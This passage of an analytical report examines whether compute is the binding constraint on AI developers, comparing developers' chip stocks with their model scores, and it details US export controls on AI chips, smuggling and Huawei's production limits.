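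They then used OpenAI's plans, in which compute keeps growing at about its past rate until roughly 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under those plans, models would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029, and would complete them 80% of the time seven years later than the old trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the years of slower growth. If the flattening at the top is real, even week-long tasks would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

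These results conflict with the convergence that Gundlach and colleagues predict. After ten years, the rich developer in their example spends about 340,000 times as much as the meek one. Under Whitfill and colleagues' power law, the rich developer's model could then do tasks about 320 times as long as the meek developer's model could, and the ratio would keep growing. Both groups expect each extra FLOP to bring less improvement, but they disagree about whether the remaining difference matters. The ability to do long tasks is closer to what developers want to sell than a slight advantage in predicting text.

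But the forecast can't prove that compute is the binding constraint, because that is an assumption of its model. In the model, experiments are the only input to better algorithms, so adding researchers has no effect. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version that includes human researchers, whose number at OpenAI grew 1.6-fold a year. In that version, halving compute growth slowed the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They didn't include AI agents, whose labour can grow much faster than that of human researchers.

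Growth in time horizons has also sped up, from roughly 3-fold a year before 2024 to about 10-fold a year by early 2026, according to *METR Time Horizons*. If compute alone explained this, OpenAI's compute should also have grown about 10-fold a year, but its stock of chips grew about 4.5-fold in 2025. Reasoning training probably accounts for part of the difference. The same analysis predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute. If the faster pace continued instead, the progress that Whitfill and colleagues expected by 2029 would come by about the end of 2027.

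### CSET's 2022 forecast

People have expected compute growth to run into limits before. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, January 2022), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argued that a slowdown was near and might already have begun. The compute used for the largest models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. At that pace, training a single model would cost more than the entire US GDP by June 2026. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, this would happen only 11 months later.

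They gave three reasons why the trend had to break within two to three years. Training was becoming too expensive. If the trend continued, by the end of 2025 training one model would take every accelerator in every cloud data centre for three years. Very large models would also be hard to train because of data traffic between chips, which they called arguably the main obstacle to larger models.

The prediction that training compute couldn't keep doubling every 3.4 months was right. Epoch AI later found that it had been doubling about every six months, which is still extremely fast. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020. Growing fourfold a year from there gives about 2 × 10^26 FLOP by February 2025, in line with the estimate for Grok-3. Doubling every 3.4 months would have given about 3 × 10^28.

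Lohn and Musser underestimated how much growth was still possible after the fastest trend ended. They thought it unlikely that anyone would soon spend $13 billion, the cost of finding the Higgs boson, on training one model. Nobody is known to have done so, but Anthropic alone now spends nearly $40 billion a year on compute. Engineers also got much larger clusters to work. One of the largest models of 2021 was trained on 4,480 GPUs, and by 2025 xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000.

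Lohn and Musser recommended that governments focus on attracting and training talented researchers instead of simply outspending rivals on compute. Better algorithms did matter a great deal, but compute also grew enormously over the same period. Lohn and Musser had expected compute growth to slow and better algorithms to make up for only part of the slowdown.

### Talent, data and money

Talent is the most common alternative to chips as the proposed binding constraint. CSET surveyed more than 400 AI researchers in universities and companies and concluded that talent was probably a bigger constraint than compute for most of them. But most researchers don't train frontier models, and those who work with small models may never need more than a few chips. At a frontier developer, AI agents can now do some of the research work, but they run on chips, so a shortage of ordinary research labour becomes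 partly a shortage of compute. It is harder for agents to fill a shortage of people who know which experiments to run or how to keep 100,000 chips working together.

**Data** could become the binding constraint if developers ran out of good text to train on. Pilz and colleagues cite a 2022 forecast that high-quality text might run out by 2026. A developer with exclusive data could then gain an advantage that chips alone couldn't match. But better algorithms can learn more from the same data, and developers now use models to generate more of it. Generating data takes compute, so a data shortage becomes partly a chip shortage. Data that models can't easily generate, such as records of how experts do their jobs, could still give one developer an advantage.

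**Money** differs from the other candidates because developers use it to buy them. It is the binding constraint when chips are available and a developer wants to buy them at the asking price but can't afford to. The Information argues that capital, rather than compute, is becoming the main bottleneck. A gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, and the consulting firm McKinsey expects data-centre demand to reach 156 GW by 2030, which could require nearly $7 trillion. Epoch AI, by contrast, concluded from Anthropic's borrowing that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit for leading developers. The two claims apply to different companies. The Information interviewed executives of Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which have to pay for chips before they can rent them out, while Anthropic could borrow with support from Google and Broadcom.

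## Whether the developers with the most compute have the best models

If chips are the main constraint on AI developers, the ones with the most compute should usually have the best models. A statistical study of 809 models seems to support this strongly. The record of the five largest American developers supports it less well, partly because their compute differs by at most a factor of three, compared with factors of thousands in the study.

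### Four sources of performance

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. "Secret sauce" is their name for whatever lets one developer get more out of the same compute than others can, such as better data, private methods or better engineering. They had each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, the harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, and fitted this equation:

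ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log10(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The left side is the log-odds of the score, after a correction for lucky guesses. It is 0 for a score of 50% and 1.39 for 80%, and it has no upper limit, which suits a test with scores capped at 100%. The period effect depends only on when the model came out, so it captures methods that the whole field adopted. The developer effect is the secret sauce, which the study estimates separately for each of ten major developers and by size group for the others. The remainder covers everything particular to one model, including specialisation, luck and errors in the data.

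Any of these effects can be converted into the amount of extra compute that would have raised the score equally:

compute factor = 10^(effect ÷ 0.79)

For example, models from the last period have log-odds 0.69 higher than models from the first, at equal compute and from the same developer. That is worth 10^(0.69 ÷ 0.79), or about 7.5 times the compute. The results for all 809 models are:

| Source of performance | Share of the differences in scores | Size, as a compute factor |
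|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 32% | 1,321-fold between the 95th and 5th percentiles |
| Methods shared by all developers | About 7% | 7.5-fold from early 2023 to late 2024 |
| The developer's own methods | 14% | Up to 61-fold |
| The individual model | 47% | 41-fold between the 90th and 10th percentiles, within a developer |

Compute explains only a third of the differences among all models, but much more among the best models. Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, scored 30%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last, scored 85%. By the study's figures, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute, which they summarise as 80–90%. Between the two models, compute added 2.9 to the log-odds, shared methods 0.7 and the developer's own methods 0.3. The remainder subtracted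 1.3, because GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently than OpenAI's models usually do.

Methods matter more for small models. In January 2023, the smallest model from a major developer that could score 15% took 10^23.1 FLOP to train. Nvidia later reached that score with 10^21.4 FLOP, about a fiftieth as much. If small developers are included, the reduction is close to 8,000-fold. Shared methods and developers' own methods contributed about equally to the 50-fold reduction, some of which may come from distillation.

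Results are similar on a second test, of difficult mathematics problems. Compute accounts for 73% of the best model's performance, and the spread between models from one developer is larger, at 186-fold.

### What the frontier result measures

A figure like 88% depends on the amount of compute used as the starting point. The published coefficients reproduce both the 77% and the 88% if compute is counted from about 10^18 FLOP, which a single H100 can do in about 40 minutes. The frontier result therefore describes the gap between the best models and tiny ones, and it would be surprising if most of that gap didn't come from compute.

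Two rich rivals are much closer together. OpenAI's cloud bill in 2025 was 2.4 times Anthropic's. If OpenAI put 2.4 times as much compute into a model, the equation would add this to the log-odds:

0.79 × log10(2.4) = 0.30

A rival's score of 80% has log-odds of 1.39. Adding 0.30 gives 1.69, or a score of about 84%. By comparison, the 41-fold spread in efficiency between models from the same developer corresponds to the difference between 80% and 93%. The advantage from compute is smaller among the 61 largest models from major developers, where the study finds a slope of 0.47 instead of 0.79. Among those models, 2.4 times the compute raises 80% to about 83%.

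The study also provides little evidence about which of the leading developers has the best methods. Its 61-fold figure compares Nvidia with small developers, and Microsoft's is almost as high, but neither had the best model. On the same scale, the estimates are about 13 for xAI, 10 for OpenAI, 9 for Anthropic, 6 for Google and 5 for Meta. The errors for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too wide to distinguish any of them from a small developer. The estimates also change with the sample. OpenAI is about twice as efficient as Meta across all models, but 31 times as efficient among the large ones.

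The developer effect is not independent of chips. If a developer finds better methods because it has more compute for experiments, the gain appears in the equation as part of the developer effect.

### Old data and estimated compute

The 7.5-fold gain from shared methods is less certain than it looks. Nearly all of it came between the first and second periods, and none between the second and third. The same calculation for the large models gives about 51-fold, mainly because it divides by a smaller slope. Mertens and colleagues also checked whether newer methods help large models more than small ones. The slope rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but the change wasn't statistically significant.

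OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely publish the training compute of their models, so the study uses estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai for 16 large closed models. The site's figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates of the chips and time the run took. In the middle of Epoch AI's ranges, 60,000 H100s running for 120 days at 40% of peak speed would do about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, a sixteenth of LifeArchitect.ai's figure.

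With the lower figure and the same coefficients, compute would explain 77% of GPT-4.5's performance, the same share as for Llama 2. Compute would still be the largest factor, but its importance would no longer be growing. When Mertens and colleagues left out all 16 models, compute still contributed about twice as much as shared methods to progress at the top.

The study also leaves out reasoning models, because nobody knows how much compute they use when answering a question. Only ten were in the data by March 2025, and including them somewhat lowered the estimate of how much progress at the frontier depends on compute. Since then, nearly every leading model has been a reasoning model.

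OpenAI's releases show how much this omission could matter. GPT-4.5, which came from the company's largest known training run at the time, scored 137.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in February 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released two months earlier, had scored 142.7. GPT-5, which probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, scored 150.0 in August 2025. A new kind of training raised scores more than a larger run did, although OpenAI's spending on research compute was also rising fast.

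### Five developers on one index

A model's training compute isn't the same thing as its developer's total compute, so to see whether the developers with the most compute lead, one has to compare the developers themselves. The table combines the estimates of total compute given earlier with the score of each developer's best model to date on the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Developer | Compute, end of 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents) | End of 2024 | June 2025 | End of 2025 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 |
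|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 142.7 | 147.5 | 155.1 | 161.7 | 161.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 135.2 | 145.8 | 153.1 | 154.6 | 157.1 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 134.3 | 143.0 | 150.0 | 162.5 | 162.5 |
| Meta | 1.00 | 129.0 | 133.0 | 133.0 | 152.6 | 155.2 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 | 130.8 | 141.0 | 146.9 | 152.1 | 156.2 |

When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, 5 points is about four months of progress.

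At the end of 2025, the five developers ranked in the same order by score as by compute, except that Meta and xAI were swapped. A random order would match at least this well about 4% of the time.

But this comparison leaves out the months between installing chips and releasing a model. The June 2026 scores are a fairer test, and by then Anthropic had moved from third place to first. A random ranking of the developers would match those scores as well as the compute ranking does about 12% of the time. Compute at the end of 2024 predicts the June 2025 scores no better. Meta's lab probably had the third most compute then, but its best model came last, 8 points behind the next lowest.

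Small differences in these scores mean little. In an earlier version of Epoch AI's index, which covered models up to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was 2 points ahead of GPT-5.2. After Epoch AI added models and tests and recalculated all the scores, GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead. Developers can also train their models to do well on particular tests. The safest reading of the September scores is that OpenAI and Anthropic were level and the other three were roughly five to six months behind.

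Scores on this index aren't available from after 1 September, but the two leaders were still level on other ratings in late November. Google has released several versions of Gemini 4, and Artificial Analysis (2026) describes the November version, Gemini 4 Neon, as a small improvement on its predecessor.

### How Anthropic competed with a smaller budget

Anthropic's cloud bill in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, but the gap that mattered for its next models was probably much smaller:

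| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud spending in 2025 | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | 2.4-fold |
| Power, end of 2025 | 1.4 GW | 1.9 GW | 1.4-fold |
| All compute, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 1.19 million | 1.74 million | 1.5-fold |
| Compute for R&D, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 0.71 million | 0.87 million | 1.2-fold |

Cheaper chips and late growth can explain why Anthropic had more compute than you would expect from its spending. The last row depends on how each company divided its chips. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 compute spending at $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for inference, so about 60% went to research and training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, which serves about a billion users, divided its compute roughly evenly between the two. If the companies divided their chips as they divided their spending,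 OpenAI had about 1.2 times as much compute as Anthropic for making its next models. In the equation by Mertens and colleagues, that would raise a score of 80% to 81%.

The timing fits this explanation. OpenAI had a larger compute advantage for most of 2025, and at the end of that year its best model was 5 points ahead. The gap in scores closed some months after the gap in compute narrowed.

Anthropic probably trained the top-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, with less compute than OpenAI had. The model took first place on 9 June 2026. Anthropic had agreed to rent Colossus 1 from SpaceX only a month earlier, too late for it to help much with the model's training. Anthropic's compute spending was also only about $3 billion in the first quarter, according to Epoch AI, while OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion over the year.

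Anthropic had led the index before, when it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. Its cloud bill that year was about two-fifths of OpenAI's. OpenAI retook the lead that September with its first reasoning models.

Better methods could easily have made up for the remaining 1.2-fold gap. If efficiency improves 3-fold a year, Anthropic's methods would have needed to be only about two months ahead of OpenAI's. No public evidence shows that they were. Mertens and colleagues found no efficiency advantage for Anthropic, but their estimates are imprecise and stop 15 months before Fable 5. Anthropic may also have gained by focusing on coding and business customers, while OpenAI spread its efforts across more products.

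### Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind

Meta is the clearest case of a developer with plenty of chips and weak results. At the end of 2024, its AI lab had about 250,000 H100-equivalents, probably slightly more than Anthropic. Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025, scored 133.0, a little less than a Claude model from six months earlier. Neither model used reasoning training, so the lack of it doesn't fully explain Maverick's low score.

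Some of Meta's compute was never available for training frontier models. The company said in early 2025 that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business rather than to generative AI. But Meta had a cluster of 100,000 H100s for frontier training. Epoch AI notes that Meta used only 32,000 of them for Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest disclosed model of 2025, which it never released.

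Meta then spent $15 billion on a deal that brought in the head of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired many researchers from competitors. Its lab's compute also roughly quadrupled during 2025. The lab's next major model, Muse Spark, scored 152.6 in April 2026, which was 6.0 points behind the best model at the time, compared with a gap of 11.6 points a year earlier. Because Meta added the researchers and the chips at the same time, nobody can say which helped more. Chips alone clearly weren't enough, though they probably let the new team catch up faster.

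xAI had the least compute of the five, so its position near the bottom is less surprising. What is surprising is how close it came in 2025. Grok 4 scored 146.9 that July, 0.6 points below OpenAI's best model, only two years after the company's founding. At the time xAI had roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents, while OpenAI probably had more than twice as many. A month later OpenAI released GPT-5 and was 3 points ahead.

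xAI's compute doubled by the end of the year, but its position got worse. At its reported utilisation of 11%, much of the new compute did little useful work. A shortage of chips may have contributed to xAI's trouble, but a company that is mainly short of chips doesn't usually rent them to a competitor, as xAI did with Anthropic from May 2026.

Google DeepMind is harder to explain. It had nearly as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI considers it quite plausible that DeepMind had more R&D compute than OpenAI that year. Alphabet reported $16.8 billion of expenses in 2025 in a category that consists mostly of shared AI research. Google also pays much less for its TPUs than OpenAI pays to rent Nvidia chips, so the same money buys more compute.

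DeepMind took first place with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and again with Gemini 3 Pro that November. By September 2026 it was 5 points behind. Part of the gap may be due to release dates, since its best score came from a Flash model, which is smaller and cheaper than its Pro models. Epoch AI also thought in May that DeepMind was behind OpenAI and Anthropic in coding by AI agents.

### Why cause and effect are hard to separate

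Good models bring in revenue, which developers spend on chips. Even if extra chips did not improve models, the most successful developers would still end up with the most chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, according to Epoch AI, and more than tripled in the next quarter. Its compute spending then rose too, and is now growing faster than OpenAI's, according to Epoch's *Leading AI companies*. A comparison made at the end of 2026 might therefore show that Anthropic has both excellent models and nearly as many chips as OpenAI, even though the models came first.

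Investors complicate this further, because they pay for chips before the revenue arrives. Epoch AI found that much of the debt behind Anthropic's data centres dates from before its revenue jumped. But Anthropic already had competitive models when that money was lent, and a developer with poor ones would have found it harder to borrow. Buying more chips can also deter investors. In April 2026, Axios cited a Bloomberg report that demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened because of its enormous spending on compute, while Anthropic had benefited from its spending discipline.

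The choice of companies also affects the result. Epoch AI began with these five because it believed they had the most compute, so the comparison leaves out developers that did well with little. It also leaves out Amazon and Microsoft, which own huge numbers of chips and train their own models. Epoch AI doesn't know how much compute their labs use. Amazon's Nova Pro scored 123.9 in December 2024, 19 points below the best model at the time. If the labs at Amazon and Microsoft turn out to have a lot of compute, the link between compute and results will look weaker.

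Even without these problems, five developers are too few for firm conclusions. A single release can change the ranking of models, and the ranges overlap so much that DeepMind could have been anywhere from first to fourth in compute at the end of 2025.

### A threshold or a ranking

Each extra chip could move a developer up the ranking, or developers could just need a minimum amount of compute to compete at all. The equation by Mertens and colleagues has no sharp minimum, but its effect is rather similar, because better methods can often make up for a small disadvantage in compute but rarely for a large one.

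A rough calculation shows how this works. Suppose two developers each make one model, and the efficiency of each model varies by chance as much as it does within a single developer in the study, 41-fold between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Some of that spread comes from small models and errors in the data, and developers take more care over their flagship models, so the last column uses a spread of only 6.4-fold, which is half as wide on a logarithmic scale. If the variation follows a bell curve on that scale, the developer with more compute has the better model this often:

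| Compute advantage | Score, if the rival scores 80% | Chance of the better model, 41-fold spread | Chance of the better model, 6.4-fold spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 81% | 54% | 57% |
| 2.4-fold | 84% | 67% | 80% |
| 10-fold | 90% | 87% | 99% |
| 100-fold | 95% | 99% | Over 99% |

With its 1.2-fold advantage over Anthropic in R&D compute, OpenAI would have had little more than an even chance of having the better model. If the advantage were 2.4-fold, the developer with less compute would still have the better model between a fifth and a third of the time. At 10-fold or more, the developer with more compute would nearly always have the better model. The calculation leaves out lasting differences between developers, such as Meta's weak results in 2025, which would make compute matter less.

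Scores on the index are broadly consistent with this. Since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have released a model with the highest score to date. Their order has changed repeatedly, with little relation to which of them had the most chips. Western developers with far less money are much further behind. On 1 September 2026, the best model from Thinking Machines, an American start-up, was 12 points below Fable 5, and the best from the French company Mistral was 20 points below, or about a year and a half of progress at the recent pace. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, is an exception, scoring slightly higher than the best models from DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI.

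The amount of compute needed to compete also rises every year. Anthropic had about 210,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, six months after it took first place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A developer with that many at the end of 2025 would have had an eighth of OpenAI's compute.

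## How export controls limit the chips Chinese developers can get

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so Chinese developers can't catch up simply by buying more. The controls now cover finished chips, the tools for making them, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and large-scale rental of chips in other countries. Some controls take effect much faster than others, and large numbers of chips have reached China despite them.

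### The rules in December 2026

Exporters need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, to send advanced AI chips to China. BIS normally refuses. The main exception is for chips no more powerful than about Nvidia's H200, which has the same peak speed as an H100 but faster memory. BIS has considered applications for these chips case by case since January 2026, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

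The exception applies only if shipments of a chip to China don't exceed half of what American customers have received. The exporter must also certify that the sale won't delay American orders, an independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must keep unauthorised users off them.

Chinese companies can't avoid the licence requirement by taking delivery outside China. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement also covers their subsidiaries abroad, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). BIS normally refuses to license exports of even the H200 to those subsidiaries.

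Two further restrictions took effect on 19 November with BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Data centres abroad now need a licence to supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Exporters also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American companies that use chips in those five countries are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

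### How BIS scores a chip

BIS decides which chips count as advanced mainly from a score called total processing performance:

score = peak speed (trillion operations per second) × bit length

Multiplying by the bit length makes speeds in different number formats comparable. An H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, but its score is almost the same either way (1,979 × 8 = 15,832 and 989 × 16 = 15,824).

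| Chip | Peak 8-bit speed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | About 1,000 | About 8,000 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 |
| Nvidia GB200 | About 4,950 | About 39,600 |

Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), exporting a chip to China requires a licence if its total processing performance score is 4,800 or more. Some weaker chips that fit a lot of performance into a small area also need one. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to stay below these limits. Under its 2026 policy, BIS reviews licence applications case by case for chips that score up to 21,000, which includes the H200 but not the Blackwell chips.

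The score doesn't measure memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory. Bandwidth often limits how fast a model can answer, because the chips have to read the model's parameters again for every token. An H20 reads about 4 terabytes per second and an H100 about 3.35. Eight H20s can therefore read a 400-gigabyte model 80 times a second, and eight H100s 67 times. In a single conversation, the H20s could generate text faster, although their score is only 15% of the H100s'.

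H100s regain their advantage over the H20 when they answer many users at once, and they are far better for training. But the H20 is still good for serving customers and for generating the attempts that reinforcement learning needs. The 2026 policy therefore adds a second limit, on memory bandwidth, of 6.5 terabytes per second. The H200 is below the limit at 4.8, while a Blackwell chip exceeds it at about 8.

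### Four years of changes

The first rule, in October 2022, restricted chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. A year later, BIS dropped the connection-speed criterion, which brought the H800 under the controls. Nvidia then replaced it with the H20.

In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 as well, because of its bandwidth. Nvidia sold none in China in the quarter that ended in July, and its H20 revenue fell by $4 billion, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. In August the administration approved H20 sales in return for 15% of the proceeds.

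In December 2025, Trump agreed to allow sales of the much more powerful H200 to China in exchange for a 25% share for the US government. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) notes that the US constitution forbids taxes on exports. The H200s therefore travel from Taiwan through the United States, where the government collects its share as an import tariff.

Washington approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's AI chips. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, and then stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, announced the halt on 17 November without giving a reason.

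### China's own limits

The Chinese government also restricts purchases of Nvidia chips because it wants the country to depend less on American technology. It has withheld approval for large imports of the H200, although Chinese companies are short of compute. AsiaOne reports that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China.

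American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so Beijing rather than Washington seems to have been holding those chips back. But the reported figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales, which would cover only 80,000 H200s if each costs about $30,000. Nvidia may have sold most of the 600,000 in earlier quarters, or the reported number may be too high.

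### Finished chips and smuggling

After a ban on sales, Chinese companies keep the chips they already own, and their compute continues to grow for a few months while they install the last deliveries. Then they fall behind quickly. Epoch AI finds that new capacity grows 2.5-fold a year worldwide. If the world's total stock grew at the same rate and China added nothing, China's share would halve every nine months.

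China has continued to add chips, partly through smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The bottom of the range is fairly solid because indictments and investigative reporting alone point to nearly 300,000, while the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling.

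Other evidence suggests a similar scale. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a gap in the 2024 and 2025 trade statistics consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips smuggled along one route. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, and they find about $11 billion worth in public trade data for 2026. At the power use given earlier, 1.5 GW is about 1 million H100s, or the equivalent of 1.8 million if all the chips were GB200s. This is well above Epoch AI's median, but it also includes most of 2026. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, bases the 1.5 GW total partly on private data that outsiders can't check.

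Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." In May 2025, he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

Epoch AI says the 300,000 well-documented chips equal about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal purchases and domestic production. Adding the median estimate for smuggling gives a rough total of 1.9 million at the end of 2025, or 1.5 to 2.8 million if only the smuggling estimate varies. All Chinese companies together therefore owned roughly as much compute as OpenAI was using, and about a tenth of what chipmakers had sold worldwide. This total excludes any chips they rented abroad.

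### Chipmaking tools

Controls on chipmaking tools take much longer to work than controls on chips. A factory keeps the machines it has, so a ban on new ones hardly affects the chips it makes this year but limits how good its chips can be several years later.

The most important chipmaking machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print a chip's smallest features. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the Dutch government doesn't allow it to sell them to China. In principle, that should keep China from making the most advanced generations of chips, according to *Balancing the Ledger*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC has to print fine patterns in several passes with older machines, which is slower and ruins more chips.

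According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030, because China's own extreme ultraviolet machines probably won't be ready before then.

Chinese factories could still obtain some restricted chipmaking equipment and components in November 2025, when a congressional committee held a hearing on loopholes in the controls. Nobody has published a figure for this leakage comparable to those for smuggled chips. In *Export Control Loopholes*, McGuire (2025) told the committee that controls on tools and chips are among the strongest instruments the United States has in its competition with China.

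Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, also got around SMIC's limits for a time. Engineers who took apart an Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, found processors from TSMC. The November 2026 rule makes it harder for designers in restricted countries to order advanced processors from foreign factories.

### High-bandwidth memory

The controls on memory came later and now limit Huawei the most. The United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China in December 2024, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* explains. Chinese companies expected the restriction and bought more than 10 million stacks of HBM beforehand, enough for 1 to 2 million of Huawei's chips. Huawei's 910C contained memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

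As a result, the restriction had little effect on production for more than a year. Huawei used much of the stockpile in 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. After that Huawei will depend on smuggled memory and on Chinese manufacturers, mainly CXMT, which is only starting to produce HBM in quantity.

The shortage is already visible in what Huawei makes. These are Epoch AI's median estimates for 2026:

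| Chip | Memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 16% of these chips use Chinese HBM. Half use no HBM at all, and Huawei sells those for the part of inference in which a model reads the user's text, which needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory bandwidth.

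### How much Huawei can make

Huawei's 1.5 million chips are equivalent to about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, but they are much faster and equivalent to 23 million H100s. The total computing power of Huawei's chips is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the high end of Epoch AI's range.

If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, Nvidia's lead would be far larger. Epoch AI breaks it into two factors:

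2026: 73 (usable HBM) × 2.7 (compute per gigabyte of HBM) ≈ 200

2028: 11 (usable HBM) × 9 (compute per gigabyte of HBM) ≈ 100

Huawei's memory shortage is easing because Chinese memory production is growing fast. Its processors, however, are falling further behind because Nvidia's improve faster, so the controls on chipmaking tools begin to matter more. Using Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei could make the equivalent of about 1 million H100s a year by 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Even if it also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese manufacturers could supply, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would reach only 11%.

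Huawei does better by other measures. An Ascend 950DT probably costs about $20,000, half as much as Nvidia's B300, and has half the memory bandwidth, so the two offer about the same bandwidth per dollar. The B300 still does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. Huawei also makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. One of its systems links 384 chips on a fast network, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72.

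Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, so developers probably get less out of its chips than the specifications suggest. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia chips after even Huawei's engineers couldn't complete a training run.

Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, illustrates these limits. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which dates construction from satellite images, work began in October 2023 and the first building was running by June 2025. By August 2026 the site had computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) puts this at about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

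China has plenty of electricity, so power isn't the main obstacle there, but the Horinger site uses a lot of it for the computing it provides. Its computing equipment uses 170 MW, or about 2,100 watts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 840 for a GB200 system. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, fewer than the 200,000 that Colossus 1 had in February 2025. By 2028, Horinger will probably use newer Ascend chips.

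### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese developer that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could often rent them in another country. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that customers could rent about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025. Chinese companies can have used only part of this capacity, but 5% of the 9 million would be 450,000, about two-thirds of the median estimate for smuggling.

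The new rule applies when a data centre, or a group of linked ones, gives Chinese companies access to chips with a combined score above 12 million. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the limit works. In H100s, it comes to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s could perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, a sixteenth of what Meta needed for its largest Llama 3 model. A Chinese developer can therefore still rent enough computing power for experiments and small models, but not for a frontier training run. Systems that only recommend posts or products are exempt.

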